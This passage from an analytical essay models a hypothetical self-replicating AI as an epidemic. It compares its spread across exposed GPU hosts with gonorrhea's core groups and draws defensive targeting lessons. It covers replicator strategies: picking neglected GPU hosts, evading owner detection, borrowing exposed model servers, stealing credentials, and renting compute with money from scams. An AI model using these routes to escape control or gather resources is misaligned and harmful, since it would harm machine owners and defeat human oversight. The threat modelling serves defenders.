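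Suppose again that 5 of every 33 vulnerable machines are GPU hosts. Let s be the ease of infecting a GPU host relative to any other machine, so that s is 2 if GPU hosts are twice as easy to infect. New infections then fall on GPU hosts and other machines in the ratio 5s to 28. For R0 to exceed 1, the number of infections each GPU host causes must be more than

(5s + 28) / 5s = 1 + 5.6/s

The last column of the table shows how long this would take at 10.2 infections per GPU per week, roughly the rate in the experiment with 33 machines.

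| Ease of infecting GPU hosts | Share of new infections on GPU hosts | Infections each GPU host must cause | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice that of other machines | 26% | 3.8 | 2.6 days |
| The same | 15% | 6.6 | 4.5 days |
| Half | 8% | 12.2 | 8.4 days |
| A tenth | 2% | 57 | 39 days |

If a copy survives for the median detection time of 10 days, it causes about 15 infections. R0 is then 3.8 in the first row, 2.2 in the second, 1.2 in the third and 0.3 in the last. Moderately better security on GPU hosts would therefore not stop this hypothetical replicator, but much better security would.

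The value of s also depends on which machines the replicator tries to infect. If it attacks GPU hosts four times as often as other machines, s is 2 even if each attack on a GPU host is half as likely to succeed.

Poor security probably also makes a machine more infectious. An owner who leaves a machine open to the internet will probably be slow to notice an intruder, and a longer infection gives the replicator more time to spread. If powerful machines are often poorly secured, the more susceptible machines also tend to be more infectious, which is the condition under which differences between hosts raise R0.

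### Open model servers

Ollama is a free program that lets people run open-weight language models on their own machines. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a login. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

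The scans recorded 7.23 million observations. The 13% of hosts that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of them, while the 36% that appeared only once accounted for less than 1%. These counts show how often each host answered a scanner, not whether it infected anything, so their resemblance to the 20/80 rule isn't evidence that a few hosts cause most infections. A server that is always on at a fixed address is seen hundreds of times, while a laptop exposed to the internet for one evening may be seen only once. At most, the number of sightings is a rough guide to susceptibility, since a replicator that searches at random times is also more likely to find a server that is always on.

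About 5,000 hosts, or 3%, come closer to the class we are looking for. SentinelLABS describes them as highly capable, and they were online 87% of the time on average. But "capable" here mainly means that they support tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other programs. Tool calling depends on the software and doesn't require a large GPU.

Most of the exposed hosts ran small models. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of hosts, and nearly as many ran smaller ones. Most models used a compressed format with 4 bits per parameter. In that format, the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take up 7 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary gaming card, whereas the models that copied themselves in the laboratory needed far larger GPUs. Some owners of large GPUs surely run small models on them, so the scan doesn't show how many hosts have large GPUs, but it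 is probably a small minority.

A replicator can't necessarily take over an open Ollama server. Strangers can use the server's models and load new ones, but they generally need another security flaw to run their own programs on it.

A replicator may not need to take over a powerful machine to use its model. Between March and May 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs caught three operators using decoy model servers to supply the reasoning for attack tools that ran elsewhere. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A replicator could borrow reasoning in the same way. The two-class model leaves this out, because in it only infected GPU hosts supply reasoning. With borrowed reasoning, copies on ordinary machines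 could spread without infecting any GPU host, as long as the open servers ran good enough models and their owners didn't close them.

### How many machines are exposed?

Published counts of open Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 200. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares two searches of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. NewMaxx (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Cyera in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*. The most recent count comes from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

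| Date | Open Ollama servers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,139 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* |
| January 2026 | 175,108, over 293 days | SentinelLABS |
| April 2026 | Over 25,000 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* |
| May 2026 | About 300,000 | NewMaxx |
| November 2026 | 7,675 | Cornelißen |

These figures don't form a trend. The SentinelLABS total includes every host that appeared at any time in almost ten months, while Rapid7 scanned on a single day. The rise between the two Shodan searches is partly due to better indexing.

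Censys has a more consistent series for AI software in general. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of servers exposing such software rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a separate survey of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web-server level.

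But a server that exposes AI software doesn't necessarily have a GPU. Of the servers Censys counted, 113,926 ran n8n, a program that automates office tasks and can call a language model running elsewhere. These servers look easy to infect. Among those whose version Censys could read, 76% had at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months behind the latest release. Attackers start to exploit serious flaws within three days on average, according to a press release from Rapid7.

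The largest group in this count is poorly secured machines that need little computing power. They may still help a replicator find GPU hosts, because n8n stores the credentials for the systems it connects to.

### A mining campaign that looked for GPUs

The best evidence that powerful machines can also be poorly secured comes from Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Its developers intend it for closed, trusted networks. Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ray control panel can run programs on the whole cluster, whereas an intruder who reaches an Ollama server would need to find a further flaw to run programs on it.

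Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo, reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when they first studied the problem. Some of the servers were decoys, and they confirmed only an unspecified portion of the rest as vulnerable or already compromised, so the total is not a count of victims.

The victims they did find belonged to a campaign that mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters. The attackers' programs checked that a machine had at least four processors, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. The programs also looked for GPUs, particularly the A100, a data-center model. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Infected clusters then searched the internet for other Ray servers to attack.

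This infection spread itself outside the laboratory and singled out hosts for their computing power. A replicator could probably do the same. But we can't determine the value of s from this campaign, because every target ran Ray and there were no ordinary machines to compare them with. Lumelsky and Elbaz also don't say how many clusters were infected or how many others each one infected.

The campaign depended on its operators more than an AI replicator would. When an infected cluster found an open Ray server, that server reported back to the attackers, who then sent the full program, which they stored on public code-sharing sites. One site removed their account on November 5, 2025, and they were using another by November 10. When that site removed them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. Mining software is also much easier to run than a large language model, since it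 works on almost any machine.

On August 17, 2026, CISA added a flaw in Ray to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, explains that this flaw, which is different from the one the miners used, involves attacks through a web browser, so it may endanger Ray installations that no internet scan would find.

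On September 2, CISA added seven more flaws, some of them in AI software (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*). One was in LiteLLM, a gateway between language models and the programs that use them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) had already described attackers breaking into LiteLLM gateways to collect credentials. The attackers' other activities included cryptomining.

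These warnings show that attackers consider AI infrastructure worth the effort, but not that it is easier to infect than other machines. The September additions also included flaws in telephone and remote-access products.

### Who owns the computing power

Companies that can afford good security own most large GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories own much of the rest.

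But Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and the customer who rents a machine can configure it badly. In the SentinelLABS scans, 32% of the exposed Ollama hosts were in the networks of the largest cloud companies, though many of these may have been cheap virtual machines without a GPU. Other customers are much more careful, including AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power. We would need to know how much of the 71% careless customers control, and Epoch's data don't show this.

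The exposed machines seem to have only a small share of the world's AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a type of data-center GPU. If each of the 5,000 capable Ollama hosts had one H100, which is a generous assumption, they would have 0.03% of that total. If each of the 230,000 exposed Ray servers had one, they would have 1.5%. The second figure could be too low, because a single Ray server can control a large cluster.

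A small exposed share doesn't rule out an epidemic; the core group that sustained gonorrhea was small too. The threshold depends on the mix of machines that the replicator can infect, so GPUs in well-guarded data centers don't affect R0 unless the replicator wastes time trying to break in. Guarding those data centers does limit how much computing power a replicator could steal. Even if the replicator infected every exposed machine in the estimates above, it would have far less computing power than any of the large cloud companies.

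### How soon owners notice

A copy on a GPU host can spread until the owner notices it, so R0 depends directly on detection time. At the rate used in the first table, a GPU host whose owner notices after two days causes about 3 infections, too few for the replicator to spread even if GPU hosts are twice as easy to infect as other machines. If the owner takes four months, the same host causes about 175, provided there are enough targets left, and the replicator spreads even if GPU hosts are only a tenth as easy to infect. Detection times vary so much that they could easily matter more than s.

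Theft of computing power can be hard to see on a bill. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, or $72 to $96 a day. But an owner who already pays for the machine around the clock pays no more when an intruder uses it.

The Ray miners also tried to hide. They often used only about 60% of a machine's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's control panel showed the GPUs as idle while a mining program was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The campaign may have begun in September 2024, 14 months before Oligo described it. Individual clusters may have been infected for less time, since new victims could have replaced those that owners cleaned up.

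A replicator would have more trouble hiding this way. It has to keep its model's weights in GPU memory, and a model that needs most of an 80-gigabyte GPU leaves little room for the owner's work. If the GPU is in regular use, the owner's programs will crash or fail to start, and somebody will probably investigate within about a day. If the GPU is idle, the replicator may go unnoticed for weeks. The best hosts for a replicator would therefore be powerful machines that their owners have more or less forgotten.

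Rapid7's scan suggests that such neglect is common among Ollama servers. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers, or 55%, showed signs of access by strangers, such as models that had suspicious names or were loaded from unknown addresses. Some traces from June were still there in November.

Owners would probably notice a replicator sooner than this, because a strange name in a list of models uses no computing power and gives them little reason to look. The scan also missed the more attentive owners, who had noticed the intrusion and closed their servers by November. Still, the old traces show that some owners don't check their servers for months.

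### Rival intruders

A replicator wouldn't be the first to look for open GPU hosts. The Ray miners often found other criminals already there. The Ray miners' programs stopped rival miners and blocked the network connections those rivals needed. Some of these programs also changed the firewall to keep other attackers out.

This is a form of preemption by a different infection already on the host. Suppose miners hold half of the vulnerable GPU hosts and block every later infection. For the replicator to reach its threshold, each GPU host it infects must then cause 12.2 infections instead of 6.6, the same as if every GPU host were half as easy to infect. Rivals that arrive later and evict the replicator would also shorten its infections.

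However, if one miner can remove another, a replicator may also be able to remove miners, and a machine with a miner on it has already been broken into. Rivals reduce R0 substantially only if they repair or otherwise block the weakness they used, as some of the Ray miners tried to do.

Intruders who only want to use a model have less reason to fight. Cornelißen lists five categories of traces found in Rapid7's scan, and the server counts for these categories add up to almost twice the number of affected servers, so many servers had more than one kind of trace. Some of these traces may have come from the same visitor, but the overlap suggests that several strangers can share an open Ollama server.

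### Renting instead of stealing

Poorly secured machines matter much less if a replicator can pay for its computing power. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI capabilities, described this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, for example through e-mail scams against businesses, and use it to rent or buy GPUs. They could get around identity checks with shell companies and spread their copies over many hidden clusters. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but it was unsure whether such agents would become an important threat.

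The replicator's growth then depends on how much its copies earn. At the A100 prices above, a copy that runs on one GPU costs $72 to $96 a day. It must earn that much to pay for itself, and twice as much to also pay for a second copy. Differences in security between machines hardly matter, because the replicator would choose the cheapest suitable GPU from a provider that asks few questions.

The large cloud companies' security would also offer less protection, because a replicator that pays to rent machines doesn't have to break into them. These companies rent out part of the 71% they own to anyone who passes their checks. But a few large companies can check their customers and close accounts more easily than thousands of separate owners can secure their machines.

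METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business e-mail scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Each $100 million would run roughly 3,000 to 4,000 A100s for a year. That is similar to the number of capable Ollama hosts, but every one of these machines would have a large GPU and no owner trying to remove the intruder. As copies multiplied, they would increasingly compete for the same victims and each would earn less, which would limit growth.

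Cryptocurrency miners face the same choice between renting and stealing. Presumably they steal because renting a GPU costs more than the coins it produces are worth. A replicator whose work earned less than the rent would also have to steal, and its spread would then depend on how well GPU hosts were secured.

The two routes can overlap, since a replicator could steal the money or account details it needs to rent GPUs. Cloud credentials are often stored on machines without a GPU. Of the open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan, 79% listed a model that runs in Ollama's cloud. A stranger could use that model through the owner's account if the server was logged in, but Rapid7 didn't test how many were. If replicators got their computing power through other people's accounts, valuable accounts would matter more than powerful hardware, as with agents that rely on a hosted model.

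### What each side has to show

Nobody has measured s. The counts of Ollama and Ray servers show that many machines are exposed, but not what fraction of all GPU hosts they represent, or whether that fraction is higher than among other machines. Researchers would have to test random samples of machines with and without large GPUs and compare what fraction of each a replicator could take over. They could do this with the owners' permission and without releasing anything that copies itself.

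A small class of poorly secured GPU hosts would probably have to be much easier to infect than other machines to dominate the spread. If 1 in 100 vulnerable machines is a GPU host, the threshold is 100 infections when all machines are equally easy to infect, and it is still more than 50 when GPU hosts are twice as easy to infect. GPU hosts would have to be 11 times as easy to infect for the threshold to fall to 10. A replicator might reach that ratio by targeting GPU hosts, as the Ray miners did, but only if it can find them without spending most of its time searching. It would also have to stay on them long enough, and the existing evidence on that comes from miners and from strange names in lists of models, not from language models that fill a GPU's memory.

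Skeptics need more than the 71% to make their case, because data on well-guarded GPUs is little evidence about the exposed ones. They would have to show that the exposed GPU hosts are too few, or their owners too quick to react, for a copy to reach another GPU host before it is removed. Data on how long real intruders have kept control of individual GPUs would help most. Cloud companies probably have such data, since they investigate customers' complaints about stolen capacity.

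The argument that replicators will rent their computing power needs different evidence, namely that a copy can earn more than its rent week after week and keep opening new accounts as providers close the old ones. If a copy could do both, the spread would depend on providers' checks on their customers, and securing exposed GPU hosts would do little to stop it.

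## Aiming control at the hosts that matter most

If a replicator depended on a small class of exposed GPU hosts, defenders could secure those machines first. Health officials have aimed gonorrhea control at likely members of core groups since the 1970s, and their experience shows what this approach requires.

### How much coverage control needs

An infection dies out once protection brings the average number of new infections per case below 1. If the protected hosts are a random sample, they must make up at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population. Differences in contact rate raise R0, so they also raise this fraction. But Woolhouse and colleagues point out that the same differences lower the coverage needed if officials can protect the hosts that contribute most to R0.

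The table applies this to the core-noncore model of gonorrhea, assuming permanent immunity. The right-hand column doubles the length of infections, which doubles R0.

| Who becomes immune | Coverage needed if infections last 25 days | Coverage needed if infections last 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Random people, all equally active | 0% | 15% |
| Random people in the core-noncore model | 20% | 60% |
| Core members only | 0.6% | 1.8% |

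In the core-noncore model, R0 is 2.5 when infections last 50 days, and the core accounts for two thirds of it. Immunizing 90% of the core, or 1.8% of the population, has the same effect on R0 as immunizing 60% of the population at random.

### Using past infection to find the core

Health officials can't observe how many partners people have, but clinics know who has had gonorrhea. In the model, core members make up 2% of the population and 13% of patients, so a measure applied to patients reaches the core more than six times as often as one applied at random. *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group* calculates the benefit of targeting patients with a hypothetical vaccine that gives six months of immunity on average.

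| Measure | Tests or doses per year, as a share of the population | Fall in new cases | Cases averted per test or dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing random people | 50% | 14% | 0.17 |
| Retesting half of treated patients | 23% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Vaccinating random people | 5% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Vaccinating a fifth of patients after treatment | 5% | 59% | 7.3 |

Retesting is about four times as effective per test as random screening, although it finds only about one and a half times as many infections per test (5.1% of tests are positive, compared with 3.5%). Most of the advantage comes from finding a larger share of infections in the core. People who test positive on a retest have caught gonorrhea twice within a short time, and about half of them are in the core, compared with only 13% of the infections found by random screening. Curing an infection found by retesting therefore prevents about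 13 later cases, while curing one found by random screening prevents about five.

Vaccinating patients after treatment is about five times as effective per dose as vaccinating at random. But past infection is only a rough guide to who is in the core, since 87% of those doses go to people outside it. If officials could identify core members directly, vaccinating about 1.2% of the population each year would be enough to eliminate gonorrhea in the model.

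Contact tracing is another way to find core members. *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, a later chapter of the same monograph, separates women from men, very active people from less active ones, and infections with symptoms from those without. It compares three ways of finding an infected woman. With the main set of parameter values, curing a woman who infected a male patient averts 16.3 cases. Curing a woman found by screening averts 6.5, and curing a woman whom the patient may have infected averts 4.5. Women who infected a patient have already transmitted gonorrhea at least once, and 71% of them are very active, compared with 20 to 23% of the women found in the other two ways. In a population with smaller differences in activity, the first figure drops to 9.9 and the other two hardly change. If everyone were alike, all three methods would be equally effective.

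American policy moved in this direction in 1975. Under the new strategy, clinics asked patients to return one week after treatment to check that it had worked, and again after four to six weeks for another test. They also made special efforts to treat the partners of anyone who tested positive again.

Retesting found gonorrhea in about 5 to 20% of clinic patients, depending on the place, and health departments continued it where it worked. Indiana had considered dropping it to save laboratory costs, but found that more than 5 to 6% of returning patients were positive and that almost none of these were treatment failures. In 1976 the state redirected resources to such patients. These figures confirm that retesting finds many infections, but the estimate of how many cases it averted comes only from the model.

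### Britain's vaccination program

In August 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country to offer a vaccine against gonorrhea to people at high risk. The vaccine, 4CMenB, was developed against a closely related bacterium that causes meningitis. In England, gay and bisexual men qualify if they have had a bacterial sexually transmitted infection in the past year or at least five partners in the past three months (Ladhani and Fifer, *The 2025 UK 4CMenB vaccine programme for GBMSM*). About 15% of gay and bisexual men in the UK meet these criteria. The government expected the program to prevent up to 100,000 cases over a decade (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *‘World-first’ gonorrhoea vaccine programme begins in England*, 2025).

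English clinics gave 36,090 first doses and 13,720 second doses between August and December 2025, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Sexually transmitted infections quarterly report, England, June 2026* (2026). The true numbers are higher because some clinics had not yet reported their doses.

The vaccine's effectiveness in these men is less clear. In observational studies, vaccinated people had 33 to 47% fewer gonorrhea infections than unvaccinated people. But UKHSA's *National gonorrhoea vaccination programme using 4CMenB vaccine* (2026) also describes GoGoVax, a randomized trial of 587 gay and bisexual men in Australia, which found no protection. The vaccine and placebo groups both had 48 infections per 100 person-years.

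About 90% of the men in the trial had already had gonorrhea, and UKHSA suggests that the vaccine may protect such people less. If so, the history that identifies likely core members would also make the vaccine less useful to them. The model's fivefold advantage depends on the assumption that the vaccine protects everyone equally well. If it worked only a fifth as well in people who had had gonorrhea, vaccinating patients after treatment would work about as well as vaccinating at random.

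Experts disagree about how much weight the trial deserves. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to an RCT of the meningococcal B vaccine* (July 2026), background notes on the British program call the trial small and say its participants may differ from the men vaccinated in England. Odile Harrison of the University of Oxford calls it large and well conducted, and notes that it agrees with an earlier French trial. Infections were so frequent that 587 men were probably enough to reveal a reduction of a third. The government's vaccine advisers reviewed the trial in June and recommended no changes. But several British doctors wanted more data before they continued to recommend the vaccine, according to i-Base, an HIV information service.

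The national figures don't settle the question either. UKHSA's *Sexually transmitted infections and screening for chlamydia in England* (2026) shows that gonorrhea diagnoses in gay and bisexual men fell by 5.9% between 2024 and 2025. In everyone else, few of whom were eligible for the vaccine, they fell by about 17%. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, diagnoses fell more in gay and bisexual men (12%) than in others (6%). But diagnoses in gay and bisexual men had been declining since 2023, and one quarter is too short to show a change in the trend. Clinics also began offering a preventive antibiotic in 2025, which may have a small effect on gonorrhea.

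UKHSA's *Surveillance of targeted 4CMenB vaccination* (2025) proposes to compare trends in eligible and ineligible people, and to follow individual men. Following individuals will be difficult because the agency can't link a patient's records across clinics. A man who is vaccinated at one clinic and diagnosed with gonorrhea at another will appear in the data as two people.

### Isolating some cases or slowing all of them

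Even when officials can't recognize superspreaders in advance, as with SARS, they can choose between measures that affect everyone and measures that affect particular cases. Lloyd-Smith and his coauthors compared the two in a 2005 paper on superspreading. Population-wide control, such as masks for everybody, reduces the infectiousness of every case by a fraction c. Individual-specific control, such as isolation, stops a fraction c of cases from infecting anyone and leaves the rest unaffected. Both reduce the average number of infections per case from R0 to (1 − c)R0, but an outbreak is more likely to die out under individual-specific control.

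Suppose R0 is 3, k is 0.16 and c is one half, so each case infects 1.5 others on average under either kind of control. If officials halve everyone's infectiousness, an outbreak that starts from one case has a 90% chance of dying out. If they isolate half of all cases at random, the chance is 95%. In general, isolation multiplies the chance that an outbreak survives by 1 − c, because the first case must also escape isolation. Surviving outbreaks are larger under isolation, since the average is the same for both kinds of control.

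With the k estimated for SARS, the most infectious 20% of cases cause 88% of infections. Isolating all of them early enough would reduce an R0 of 3 to 0.36, while isolating a random 20% of cases would reduce it only to 2.4. Officials often identify superspreaders too late to do this, but they can trace infections backward to find whoever infected a patient. That person is more likely than the average case to be a superspreader, and may have infected others whom nobody has found yet. Wegehaupt and colleagues report that studies of COVID-19 recommended combining backward tracing with the usual tracing of people whom a patient may have infected.

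### How targeting fails

Woolhouse and colleagues warn that a program will be much less effective than expected if it doesn't reach the whole top group. Suppose R0 is 4 and the top 20% of hosts supply 80% of it. Protecting all of them cuts the average to 0.8 new infections per case, so the infection dies out, but protecting a random half of them cuts it only to 2.4, so the infection persists. The half that a program misses may spread more infection than a random half would, because people who avoid clinics probably also stay infected for longer.

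A program can also lose its effect as people move in and out of the core. If people without immunity replace half of the core each year, a campaign that immunizes 90% of it will leave only about 45% immune a year later. Officials would have to keep identifying new members, which costs money. Woolhouse and colleagues say targeting may be preferable on economic grounds if finding and treating the top 20% costs less than treating everyone. In the eight-group chapter, general screening had to test about 50 women to find one infection, but adding a test to an examination a woman was already having cost much less than tracing and examining a patient's partner. The method that averts the most cases per infection found may therefore not avert the most per dollar.

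Finally, naming a core group can stigmatize people who don't belong to it. The chapter on the core group suggested gay men and prostitutes as possible members, and noted that officials could identify people at high risk by age, sex, race and census tract. Such categories include many people at low risk. By the British criteria, about 85% of gay and bisexual men are not at high enough risk to qualify for the vaccine. People who expect blame may also avoid clinics or refuse to name their partners, which withholds the information that targeting requires. Asking people about their recent infections and partners is fairer and more accurate than relying on such categories. The British program still focuses on gay and bisexual men, but clinicians may offer the vaccine to others at similar risk, such as some sex workers.

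### Securing exposed GPU hosts first

Computers are easier to target in one respect, because anyone can scan the internet for exposed machines before an infection starts. In the two-class model of an AI replicator, R0 is 2.2 if GPU hosts are as easy to infect as other machines and their owners take 10 days to notice an infection. Among 1,000 vulnerable machines, about 152 would be GPU hosts. Defenders would have to secure about 550 machines to bring R0 below 1 if they chose at random, but only 83 if they chose GPU hosts.

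Securing the other 848 machines and leaving the GPU hosts open would achieve nothing in this model, because each infected GPU host would still infect 2.2 other GPU hosts. In practice it would help somewhat, since ordinary machines can give a replicator a route to more GPU hosts.

Scans don't reliably show which machines have a large GPU, and after finding a machine, defenders must still get somebody to secure it. SentinelLABS argues that security teams often can't identify who is responsible for open Ollama hosts. It couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method. The share whose owners can't be identified is probably larger, because knowing that an address belongs to a home internet provider doesn't identify the customer. Cloud companies can disable a customer's exposed machine, but nobody has similar control over a computer in someone's home.

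If GPU hosts were distributed like the Ollama hosts, the largest cloud companies could secure 32% of them, which would reduce R0 from 2.2 to 1.5. If defenders reached every host except those on residential or unclassified networks, R0 would still be about 1.06. Defenders may do better than these estimates, because large GPUs are probably more common in data centers than in homes.

Secured machines can also become exposed again, for example when an owner reopens an Ollama server to the internet for convenience. Suppose defenders secure 60% of GPU hosts, which reduces R0 to 0.9. If owners reopen a tenth of the secured hosts within a month, only 54% of all GPU hosts are still secure and R0 rises to slightly above 1. Removing a replicator without closing the opening it used is even less durable. Rescanning previously exposed machines, the equivalent of retesting patients, would cost very little.

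### When partial protection is enough

Chen and Ji are pessimistic about partial protection. They modeled defenses spread evenly over the internet against worms that concentrate on addresses where vulnerable machines are common. If the non-uniformity factor is 50, such a worm initially spreads 50 times as fast as one that probes at random. A perfect defense would have to cover 98% of machines to slow it to the random worm's speed. In their simulation, covering 80% with a nearly perfect defense slowed the worm only a little early on.

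But a random worm's speed makes it hard to contain. In their formula, a defense that covers 80% of machines and blocks 99% of attacks on them reduces the initial rate of infection by 79%. When a worm can infect nearly all its targets in half an hour, even a fivefold delay leaves people hardly any time to respond. The same reduction would help more against a replicator that needs days to produce each new copy, and would make it die out if its R0 had been below 4.8.

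Defenders can also do better by concentrating protection where vulnerable machines are most common. Take the earlier example of four subnets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 vulnerable machines and a worm that attacks only within its own subnet. Before any machines are protected, an infected machine is, on average, in a subnet with 52 vulnerable machines. Protecting half of the machines in every subnet reduces this average to 26, but protecting the same number, 50, in the crowded subnet alone reduces it to 14.

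### A replicator that changes hosts

Gonorrhea can't switch to another way of spreading when a clinic immunizes its core group, but an AI replicator might switch once defenders had secured the exposed GPU hosts. It could look for GPU hosts inside private networks, use open model servers for its reasoning or run smaller models on cheap devices.

In the two-class model, if all GPU hosts were secure, each infected ordinary machine would have to cause about 1.2 infections for the replicator to persist. This would be hard to achieve with current cheap devices. The 15 Android TV boxes in Anthropic's test would together need about four and a half days per target. At that speed, each box would have to stay infected for about 80 days to cause that many infections, even if every attack succeeded. Many owners might not notice an infected TV box for that long, but most attacks would probably fail. Better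 small models would shorten the time. Securing GPU hosts first is therefore a good way to stop replicators that need large models, and would at least slow down those that don't.

Some measures work against several of these routes. Requiring a login on an open model server makes it harder both to take over the machine and to use its model. Protecting stored credentials is at least as important, because they can give access to both private GPU hosts and cloud accounts. Defenders who ranked machines only by computing power would miss many machines that store credentials.
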